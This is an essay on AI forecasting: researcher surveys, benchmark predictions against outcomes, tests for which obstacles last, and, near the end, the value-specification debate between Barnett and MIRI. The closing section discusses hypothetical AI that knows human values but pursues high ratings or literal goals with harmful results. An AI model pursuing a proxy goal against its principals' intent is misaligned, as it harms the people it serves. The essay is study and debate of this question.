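Surveys of what methods can achieve are rarer than surveys about dates. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) included such a question in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that tries to get computers to handle human language. Although 480 people completed the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of everyone who had published that much.

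One survey statement was that, given the computing power and data "that could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of established ..." would "be sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% of respondents agreed or weakly agreed.

Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. The average guess was 47%, which was 30 points too high and the largest error in the survey. Some of the error probably reflects uncertainty, since people who don't know tend to guess near the middle, and most of the average guesses were closer to 50% than the true figures were. But uncertainty can't explain the guesses on two other questions. Half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions built in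 by experts, yet the average guesses for both were well below 50%. Respondents did overestimate their colleagues' faith in scale.

Any history that relies on what people remember "the field" believing may be unreliable. In 2022, a well-connected researcher might have reported that opinion on scale was evenly divided, when five in six researchers were against it.

The sample probably leaned towards sceptics. About 73% of respondents worked in academia, where few people had the computers to train large models, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the main professional association's members.

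It is too early to score most of the answers:

- **Scale is enough for any important problem.** The deadline is 2100, and a single stubborn problem would refute the statement. Language models have since solved much of what the field worked on, which makes the 17% look better than they did in 2022. How much better depends on whether later training methods, such as rewarding a model for reaching answers that a computer can check, count as "established existing techniques".
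- **Explicit linguistic structure is necessary.** Leading systems translate, summarise and answer questions without it. However, the statement needs only one important problem to be true, so it isn't refuted yet.
- **Linguistics or cognitive science will clearly inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030.** This got 61% support, which surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem to meet the condition. It falls due in four years.
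- **Funding and jobs will fall by at least half from their peak within ten years.** This got 30%. It hasn't happened, but there are more than five years to go.

### The 2025 AAAI survey

Three years later, sceptics were still the majority. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and about a fifth were students. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question covered every current approach, although the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models.

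Participants could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other systems with bodies, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475 participants.

The same caution applies to a widely reported result about symbolic AI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* says most members thought a large amount of symbolic AI, an older kind of AI, would be needed to match human intelligence. In the survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, but that was about 160 people, or a third of everyone who took part.

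The answer about AGI can't be scored, because it has no date and people disagree about what would count as AGI. The answer about symbolic techniques can be partly scored, and it looks poor, because systems built around neural networks have since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. These systems often use symbolic tools, such as code and proof-checking programs, which a defender of the answer could point to, but it would be a stretch to call those tools half of the network's reasoning.

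Around 60% of respondents also doubted that the problems of AI systems making false statements, or being untrustworthy more broadly, would soon be solved, and so far neither has been.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts about benchmarks are easier to score because they include numbers and dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

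| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
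| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two benchmarks were well above average, so most other people missed by more. Nearly everyone was wrong about mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that rank by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

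Todd blames part of the error on assuming that benchmark scores rise by equal steps. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months will expect 12% after another two years, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 64%. Progress had also sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed that it would fall about halfway back to the older, slower trend, but it stayed on the faster one.

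All these forecasts cover the same short period, so they are not independent evidence. A single unexpected acceleration would make most of them too low.

Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares another set of forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median was 20 points too low. A 2016 survey, which asked 352 AI experts when machines would reach 32 milestones, also held up well at first. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the experts' overall view of the pace of progress to be "just right".

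A few people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI progress speeding up sharply until it produced superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later revised that figure to about 75%.

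Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, even though they underestimated what the systems could do.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that researchers keep expecting too much because of four mistaken assumptions:

1. Success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
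2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
3. A program that researchers describe with words such as "read" or "understand" does what those words mean for people.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body.

The warning about misleading labels has held up best. Drew McDermott had made the same complaint in 1976. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics" and suggested giving program parts meaningless names to see whether they still seemed impressive. Benchmark names can mislead in the same way, as happened with the Winograd schemas. The warning about easy and hard tasks, a version of Moravec's paradox, still applies to housework.

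The claim about narrow tasks has a mixed record. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did not lead to general intelligence, and neither did IBM's quiz-playing system Watson. But Mitchell also gave a description of GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence as an example of premature excitement. Later models built with the same basic method write software, translate and prove theorems. They are far more general than GPT-3, whether or not they count as generally intelligent.

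Mitchell's claim that human-like intelligence depends on a body and emotions has held up worst, at least as a guide to what machines can do. AAAI's panel similarly wrote in 2025 that agents acting in the real world need common sense "which can only come from interaction", but language models had already learned a great deal of common sense from text. Mitchell could still be right about human-like intelligence, but AI has progressed without a body or emotions.

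### Errors about dates and errors about methods

Simon's chess forecast was wrong about the date, but a computer did become champion using tree search, a method researchers already had in the 1950s. Most respondents to the 2022 survey, by contrast, gave no date and said that no amount of extra computing power and data would make existing methods sufficient.

A forecast of an early date fails if the forecaster has missed a single serious obstacle, whereas a claim that a method will stall fails if more scale overcomes the obstacles people have already noticed. Language researchers in 2022 knew of many things that models did badly, and often took them as signs of a limit when the next few models would do them well.

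Learning from overly optimistic forecasts can make researchers more likely to underestimate progress. According to AAAI, researchers learned from the field's winters "to be careful and avoid speculating about the future". This was sensible advice about dates, but it gave them no way to tell whether a method's progress was about to stop. In 2022, a researcher who had responded by doubting every large claim would have been further from the truth than one who extended the trend.

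Forecasts have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic in every period. McCarthy underestimated tree search in 1974, and car companies' predictions in the 2010s were years too early. Simon had only a few small programs as evidence, so he could not have measured a trend. Forecasters in 2025 had several years of benchmark scores, and many of them expected progress to slow down.

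## Which rules of thumb would have predicted the outcomes

Experts' general impressions have been a poor guide to which obstacles would last. Narrower questions might be a better guide, but only if researchers could have answered them at the time.

### Seven tests

- **Proof.** Does a theorem rule out success, and do its assumptions hold for the systems people are building? If so, expect the obstacle to stay. If not, the test gives no verdict.
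- **Restatement.** Can people describe the obstacle without the vocabulary of the current method? If they can, the next method will probably meet it too. If they can't, it may disappear along with the method.
- **Record.** Have people left plentiful examples of the solution? If they have, a system may be able to learn from them.
- **Checking.** Can someone check cheaply whether an attempt succeeded? If so, researchers or a training procedure can make many attempts and keep what works.
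- **Worst case.** Must the system succeed on every input, or only on typical ones? Obstacles of the "every input" sort should last longer.
- **Trend.** Do errors fall steadily with scale? If they do, expect the obstacle to go.
- **Return.** Has the same complaint appeared under more than one method? If it has, expect it to appear under the next.

The table scores whether each obstacle lasted, which is easier to judge than whether it was deep, because several cases are borderline on depth. An obstacle "went" if researchers solved it as stated or if it dissolved, and "stayed" if it returned in a new form or is still open. A dash means the test gives no answer, and a question mark means people at the time could reasonably have answered either way. The table omits driving, which companies have solved on some roads but not others.

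| Version of the problem, and date of judgement | Outcome | Proof | Restatement | Record | Checking | Worst case | Trend | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame problem in logic (1986) | Went | – | goes ✓ | stays ✗ | goes ✓ | stays ✗ | – | goes ✓ |
| Picking out what is relevant (1987) | Stayed | – | stays ✓ | goes ✗ | stays ✓ | goes ✗ | – | stays ✓ |
| Getting common sense into a machine (1984) | Went | – | stays ✗ | ? | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | – | stays ✗ |
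| Using words well without senses (2020) | Went | – | stays ✗ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | stays ✗ |
| Words meaning something to the machine (1990) | Stayed | – | stays ✓ | stays ✓ | stays ✓ | – | – | stays ✓ |
| Coping with unusual but innocent cases (1987) | Went | – | stays ✗ | goes ✓ | stays ✗ | goes ✓ | – | goes ✓ |
| Resisting an opponent (2013) | Stayed | – | stays ✓ | stays ✓ | stays ✓ | stays ✓ | – | stays ✓ |
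| Training more than one layer (1969) | Went | – | goes ✓ | stays ✗ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | – | goes ✓ |
| Learning grammar from any amount of text (1967) | Went | – | stays ✗ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | – | – |
| Learning grammar from a child's share of words (1980) | Stayed | – | stays ✓ | stays ✓ | goes ✗ | goes ✗ | – | – |
| Naming objects in photographs (1966) | Went | – | stays ✗ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | – | goes ✓ |
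| General housework by robots (1991) | Stayed | – | stays ✓ | stays ✓ | goes ✗ | ? | – | stays ✓ |
| **Right, out of verdicts given** | | 0 of 0 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 11 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 8 of 10 |

Restatement did no better than always predicting that the obstacle would disappear, which would have been right in 7 of the 12 cases.

At least three of the seven obstacles that went away (the frame problem in logic, training more than one layer, and naming objects) needed a new idea first, so an obstacle can go away without having been merely an engineering problem. The tests are better at predicting whether an obstacle will last than what it will take to remove it.

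### Why the tests hit and missed

The Proof test didn't settle either case, because the theorems about perceptrons and grammar didn't cover the systems that eventually succeeded. It was still useful, since anyone who relied on those theorems without checking their assumptions would have confidently made two wrong predictions.

Asking whether an obstacle can be restated in ordinary words is informative only when the answer is no. People could describe two of the obstacles only in the language of a method, frame axioms for one and layers of weights for the other, and both went away. Of the ten that people could describe in ordinary words, five went away and five remained. Almost any failure can be described that way, for example as "it can't name the objects in a photograph", so an ordinary description doesn't show that an obstacle is deep.

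The Record test was wrong in two cases where somebody invented a formal device. Reiter did not need examples to devise successor-state axioms, and nobody had to collect examples to invent backpropagation, whereas the test applies to things a machine can learn from data. It was also wrong about relevance, but only narrowly. People's writing is full of choices about what matters, and language models learned a great deal from it, but they still overlook things.

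Checking was right in the most cases, although Return was right in a slightly larger share of its predictions. Checking's misses have different causes. In 1987, nobody could easily check how an expert system would behave on cases its builders hadn't thought of, yet broad training mostly removed the problem. Conversely, housework is easy to check, since anyone can see whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher, but it is hard to practice because each attempt takes minutes and may break a plate.

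Record and Checking agreed in five cases and were right in all five. A plausible reason is that a learning system improves either by copying good examples or by making attempts that are scored. Progress is likely when both good examples and a way to score attempts are available, and developers have little to train on when neither is.

The Return test failed twice, both times on obstacles that language models removed. By 1984, both hand-written rules and word statistics had been criticized for lacking common sense, which looked like strong evidence that the next method would lack it too. The test worked better on obstacles created by opponents. Spammers had been fooling email filters for a decade before anyone published an altered image of a school bus that fooled an image classifier.

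The trend test could be applied to only one of these cases, because hardly anyone measured errors against scale before the 2010s. It predicted that outcome correctly, but a single case is almost no evidence that the test is reliable, even though it is now probably the one AI companies rely on most.

### "Artificial Addition"

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a world where people can add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators use a giant table of sums, typed in by experts, that covers numbers up to a hundred. The calculators return an error for two hundred plus two hundred. Experts argue about whether the machines need more facts, a childhood spent observing apples, or a computer as powerful as the brain. They lack an understanding of arithmetic, which would let them replace the table with a short procedure.

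When researchers keep adding special cases, it is a sign that they are missing an idea. Yudkowsky's real example was a burglar alarm. If it sounds, there was probably a burglar, but if you then hear that there was a small earthquake nearby, there probably wasn't. Researchers had tried to formalize this kind of retraction with dozens of nonmonotonic logics, patching each one when it gave a silly answer.

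Judea Pearl's graphical models handle it with probabilities. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in 1,000, independently, and the alarm sounds whenever either happens and never otherwise. After the alarm, the chance of a burglary is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 50%

Once you learn that there was an earthquake, that is enough to explain the alarm, and the chance of a burglary drops back to 0.1%. The drop follows from the arithmetic, so nobody has to write a separate rule for it.

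Yudkowsky's rule would have correctly predicted trouble for frame axioms and Cyc. It also fits the defences against adversarial attacks, which attackers keep breaking after researchers patch them. But ordinary engineering produces special cases too, so a sharper test would be whether each patch makes the next one less necessary. Lenat predicted that Cyc would reach this point, but apparently it never did.

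The essay was less accurate about remedies. The proposals it mocks include an arithmetician that learns "by exploring the Web", neural networks whose makers never understand how they add, and waiting for more computing power. Language models combine all three, and they learned some arithmetic that way.

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that GPT-3, which got a fifth of three-digit sums wrong, had not learned addition, and that he had in mind programs that download facts into a table. But he also wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," and language models worked even though their developers had not known they would. One suggestion in *the world where llms are possible* (2023), a post and discussion that revisits the parable, is that some elegant theory of intelligence may still exist, but working backwards from language turned out to be easier than finding it.

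A growing number of patches is decent evidence that the current method is missing something, but it is little help in judging whether people must understand what is missing before a machine can have it.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Rich Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes theirs by using far more computation. He identified search and learning as the two general methods that seem to keep improving with computation.

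Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. Statistical models that did much more computation beat those systems, and over the following decades most of language processing became statistical.

This explains much of the history of common sense and vision. It predicts which approach will succeed if any does, but not whether one will or how soon. Sutton wrote that massively more computation becomes available in slightly longer than a typical research project, yet he also wrote that Go took 20 years longer than chess. The rule is also little help in judging whether systems can be made to resist opponents, since enormous increases in scale have so far not produced one that nobody can fool.

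Within a week Rodney Brooks, who had built robots without stored descriptions of the world, published a reply called *A Better Lesson*. He said that researchers had moved their ingenuity elsewhere, not removed it. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and people choose and label the training data. He gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red, but nobody had built in a way to recover an object's true colour from the camera's signal.

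He also objected that chips were improving more slowly, that large training runs were already too expensive for university departments, and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

Brooks was right about where researchers' ingenuity went, and right that universities would fall behind. He was less accurate about what people need to build into a network. He expected that a network would need many times more computation if it had to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. In 2020 a Google team trained transformers, which have much less of this knowledge built in, on several hundred million pictures. The transformers matched or beat the best convolutional networks and took less computation to train.

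Much of the disagreement is about what counts as building in knowledge. Sutton later said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the essay was not an argument against "fancy algorithms", so long as they improve with computation. On that reading, designing the transformer is consistent with the essay, and the two positions are fairly close.

Sutton's doubts about language models are more damaging to the rule as a forecasting tool. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said it was "an interesting question" whether they were a case of the bitter lesson. They fit it in using massive computation, but they also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge, and Sutton expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In the Sequoia interview he called language models both a positive and a negative example, and described training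 on artificially generated data as "just a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one.

Patel asked why a system couldn't start as a language model and then learn from experience. Models trained that way had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, but he made an exception for mathematics, where a system can work out consequences without learning how the physical world behaves.

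Patel's position has held up well for mathematics and programming. It is too early to judge it in other areas. But if the rule's author and the people who most often cite it disagree about the field's largest success, the rule is too open to interpretation to settle a case in advance.

### How much hindsight is in the scores

Anyone proposing these tests in December 2026 already knows how the 12 cases turned out, so they would have left out any test that fit the cases badly.

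Chance alone could also produce a high score. Random guessing on all 12 cases would get nine or more right about 7% of the time. With five such tests, at least one would do that well nearly a third of the time. And there are fewer than 12 independent cases, because language models account for four of the seven obstacles that were overcome. A test that happened to suit language models therefore got credit four times.

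Hindsight can bias the answers themselves. The best example is the Record test, applied to common sense in 1984. Lenat considered carefully whether people had left plentiful examples in ordinary text and answered no, though the opposite now seems obvious. The table therefore has a question mark there, where a less careful scorer would have given the test another tick.

### Four more cases

Four cases that played no part in choosing the tests provide a partial check on them. They can expose a test that fitted the first 12 cases by luck, but they are not a clean experiment, because their outcomes are also known.

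| Case, and date of judgement | Outcome so far | Proof | Restatement | Record | Checking | Worst case | Trend | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the best Go players (2004) | Went | – | ? | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | stays ✗ | stays ✗ |
| Proving famous open conjectures (December 2024) | Went | – | stays ✗ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | goes ✓ | stays ✗ |
| False statements by language models (September 2025) | Shrinking, not gone | – | stays | stays | goes | ? | stays | stays |
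| Settling P versus NP (2008) | Stayed | stays ✓ | stays ✓ | stays ✓ | goes ✗ | stays ✓ | – | stays ✓ |

**Go.** In his 2004 slides, McCarthy again blamed the weakness of Go programs on the lack of a way to break up a position, and wrote that work on this was "hardly started". He was describing a gap in his own logical method, so Restatement would have suggested that the obstacle might be overcome. The question mark is there because the rule would have given the opposite answer to someone who described the obstacle only as programs being unable to tell who was winning.

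Record and Checking both predicted the outcome correctly, because players had recorded many strong Go games and the rules determine who won. AlphaGo learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then from playing against itself. Trend was wrong because in 2004 faster computers did little for Go programs. Two years later researchers began judging a position by playing many quick random games from it to the end, and after that more computation helped a great deal. A flat trend can mean that one method has stalled while another is about to succeed.

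**Research mathematics.** AI solved a famous open problem decades earlier than most AI researchers had forecast at the end of 2024. Four of the seven tests would have given a better forecast. Mathematicians had published centuries of proofs to learn from, and a proof-checking program can verify every step of a new proof written in its language. Nobody needed a system that could prove every true statement, so Gödel's and Turing's theorems did not apply. Scores were also rising fast. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems, and four months later its o1 solved 74%.

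The Return test failed again because critics had complained about machine mathematics under every method since the 1950s. It was right in eight of its ten original verdicts but only one of the three here that can be scored.

**False statements.** Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which developers call hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that this is unavoidable under certain conditions, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result.

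They begin with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Mix true statements with an equal number of random errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that can't sort them well will also produce errors of its own, at a rate of at least

2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The middle term is tiny for a fact like a birthday, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text it learned from, and training on text normally keeps it small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones when it hasn't learned a person's birthday, and its error rate on those birthdays is high. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only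 once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The conditions matter as much as they did for Gold's theorem. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so the bound does not cover models later trained to decline. The bound also does not concern truth in the usual sense. *Innovation* (2026), a paper that builds on the 2023 framework, notes that a "fact" in that framework is a statement that the source of the training documents could have produced.

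Kalai and colleagues say the problem persists because of how people grade models. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model trained to score well learns to guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

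That makes the problem look like engineering, and the latest figures support that view. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. In November 2025, on the test's first version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for a newer Google model on version 1.1, the lowest of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate is still defined the same way, that model gives wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of the remaining 55%).

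The table's predictions for this case still lean towards "stays". Record predicts this because no human text contains examples of when a particular model should say that it doesn't know. Trend also pointed that way in 2025, because OpenAI's o3 had made more false statements about people than the older o1. Those predictions now look too pessimistic for short factual questions, but the problem persists in practical use. Voss cites a tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, though much of that rise presumably reflects more lawyers using the tools.

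**P versus NP.** The question is whether P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, is the same as NP, the class whose solutions they can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. This is the only case here in which the Proof test produces a result, because researchers have proved that whole families of existing techniques can't settle the question.

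The earliest of these barriers dates from 1975. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an "oracle", a device that answers one fixed type of question in a single step. They built one oracle that makes the two classes equal and another that makes them different. Many standard arguments work the same way whether or not the computers have an oracle. Such an argument can't settle whether the classes are equal, because its conclusion would have to hold with both oracles.

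In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a barrier to another family of arguments, those based on a recognisable property that hard problems have and easy ones lack. If a widely believed assumption in cryptography is true, no property of the usual kind can separate the two, because it could also be used to break codes that the assumption implies are secure. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson added a third barrier in 2008 for newer algebraic techniques.

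These theorems are the closest thing to formal evidence that an obstacle is deep. They show that more work with the listed techniques will fail, though not that the question is unanswerable. The theorems about perceptrons had the same form and were also right about the method they covered. Ease of checking was a poor predictor here, since a proof would be easy to verify but no one has found one. Anyone who thinks P and NP differ should expect this, because they already believe that some problems are easy to check and hard to solve.

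### Where checking is expensive

Record and Worst case correctly predicted all three scorable new cases, and Checking predicted two. Recent comparisons of AI systems also give Checking some support. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

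Someone who expects scaling to keep working could answer that models will learn to do open-ended work next, since they already write and translate well and neither skill is easy to check automatically. But models had an enormous number of written examples of both to copy. Good research leaves some written record too, although published papers omit most of the dead ends and the judgement about which questions to drop.

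An easy check also has to measure the right thing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. Under the Checking test as stated, predicting sepsis would have looked easy because anyone could compute the tool's score.

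## Specifying human values: an alignment obstacle that partly dissolved

In the 2000s and 2010s, writers on AI risk argued that human values are too intricate to write down. They expected any goal a programmer gave a machine to leave something out, and they thought a very powerful machine would sacrifice whatever was missing, with disastrous results. Language models have since learned a great deal about what people value without anyone writing it down, and researchers disagree about how much of the worry that removes.

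### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome happens. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, which meets the condition you set because it moves her further from the centre.

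You don't think to forbid blowing up the building, because a human rescuer would never consider it. If you add a rule against explosions, the person you want rescued may fall out of a window and break her neck. However many rules you add, they still omit something you care about, such as her health, her state of mind or, to a lesser extent, the family dog. Yudkowsky compared adding these rules to the endless table of sums in his parable about addition, and concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

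Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness can't define happiness with another English phrase, because the definition has to end in mathematical operations and memory addresses. Simpler goals fail in other ways. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, recounts that Bostrom thought an AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces. If the programmer ruled out interfering with facial muscles, the AI could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

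Yudkowsky did not think that learning from examples was an easy solution. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he discussed a proposal to train a machine to recognise happiness in faces and voices, then use what it learned as the values of a more powerful machine. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures of 65,536 black or white dots, and every way of sorting them into happy and unhappy is a different concept. Any set of examples that people could label would fit a vast number of these concepts. Which one the machine learned would depend on its built-in biases, and it might count tiny models of smiling faces as happiness.

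The worry combines three claims about what is hard:

- Knowledge: getting a machine to represent what people value.
- Direction: making the machine's behaviour depend on that representation.
- Pressure: keeping the results good when a very capable system searches hard for the outcome that scores best.

### What language models changed

Nobody has defined happiness in a programming language, but language models learned about it from text, as they learned the common sense that Cyc's builders had tried to write by hand. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*, three leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, were still debating in 2019 whether anyone would ever get AI to understand human values. At the time, the most prominent systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing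 against itself, which taught it nothing about human values.

In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios that people had already rated. The correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, though some of the scenarios may have been in its training data. In a 2025 study also led by Dillion, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than the *New York Times* ethics columnist's advice on the same dilemmas. The same year, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so the models' advice on a dilemma could flip when the researchers reworded the question.

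These studies used models released between 2022 and 2024. Current models can work for hours from a few lines of instruction, and to do so acceptably they have to guess much of what the user left unsaid.

Knowing what someone wants is different from doing it, as early language models showed. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with more requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old, because it predicted text and a list of similar requests was a plausible continuation. In 2022 they trained models further on example answers and human ratings. People preferred the answers of one of these models, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest model this way took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 presumably had most of the relevant knowledge already,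 and a fairly small amount of further training made the model use it.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should have made some pessimists more hopeful, namely Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

Barnett's argument concerned a function that anyone can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and judges how good it is about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when someone asks. Barnett thought this was close to solving what MIRI had called the value identification problem. He did not accuse MIRI of having expected AI to misunderstand people, and he left open the separate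 problem of making an AI care about the answers.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to go into the AI's preferences, and getting it there is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but would fail for other reasons.

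Bensinger pointed out that a programmer could just as easily tell an AI to phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Another participant answered that a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. That is an advantage, but it doesn't ensure that the rest of the system follows the model's judgement.

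A more technical reply concerned how much information it takes to specify a goal. By this argument, an AI that understands human values better need not have better motives. Suppose that describing human values from scratch takes ten million bits, and describing "whatever gets high ratings" takes a thousand. An AI that already has both concepts might need only 20 bits to pick out human values and 10 to pick out high ratings. Human values are now vastly easier to specify, but if training favours simpler goals, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the AI is still 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to end up pursuing high ratings as human values. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether training selects goals this way.

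### What the older texts say

The older texts support MIRI's defenders on whether a superintelligence would understand people. In its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI wrote that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal would not necessarily pursue it. People know that evolution favoured sex because it produces children, yet they use contraception. Bostrom held the same view. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on such failures, the AI in his example would know what its programmers had meant but would still have the goal of making people smile.

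Barnett has better support on whether people could specify the goal. The same MIRI agenda called writing out an operator's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse has told it only to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI, and the first difficulty he listed was that the broom's goal left out other things Mickey cared about. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 introduction to these ideas, retells the story of the Outcome Pump and warns that a mind unlike ours "wouldn't know what not to do". This claim about what such a mind would know has turned out to be wrong for language models.

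However, MIRI's agenda also suggested that machines could learn values from training data, as they had learned to recognise cats. So MIRI had not assumed that somebody would have to write the values by hand.

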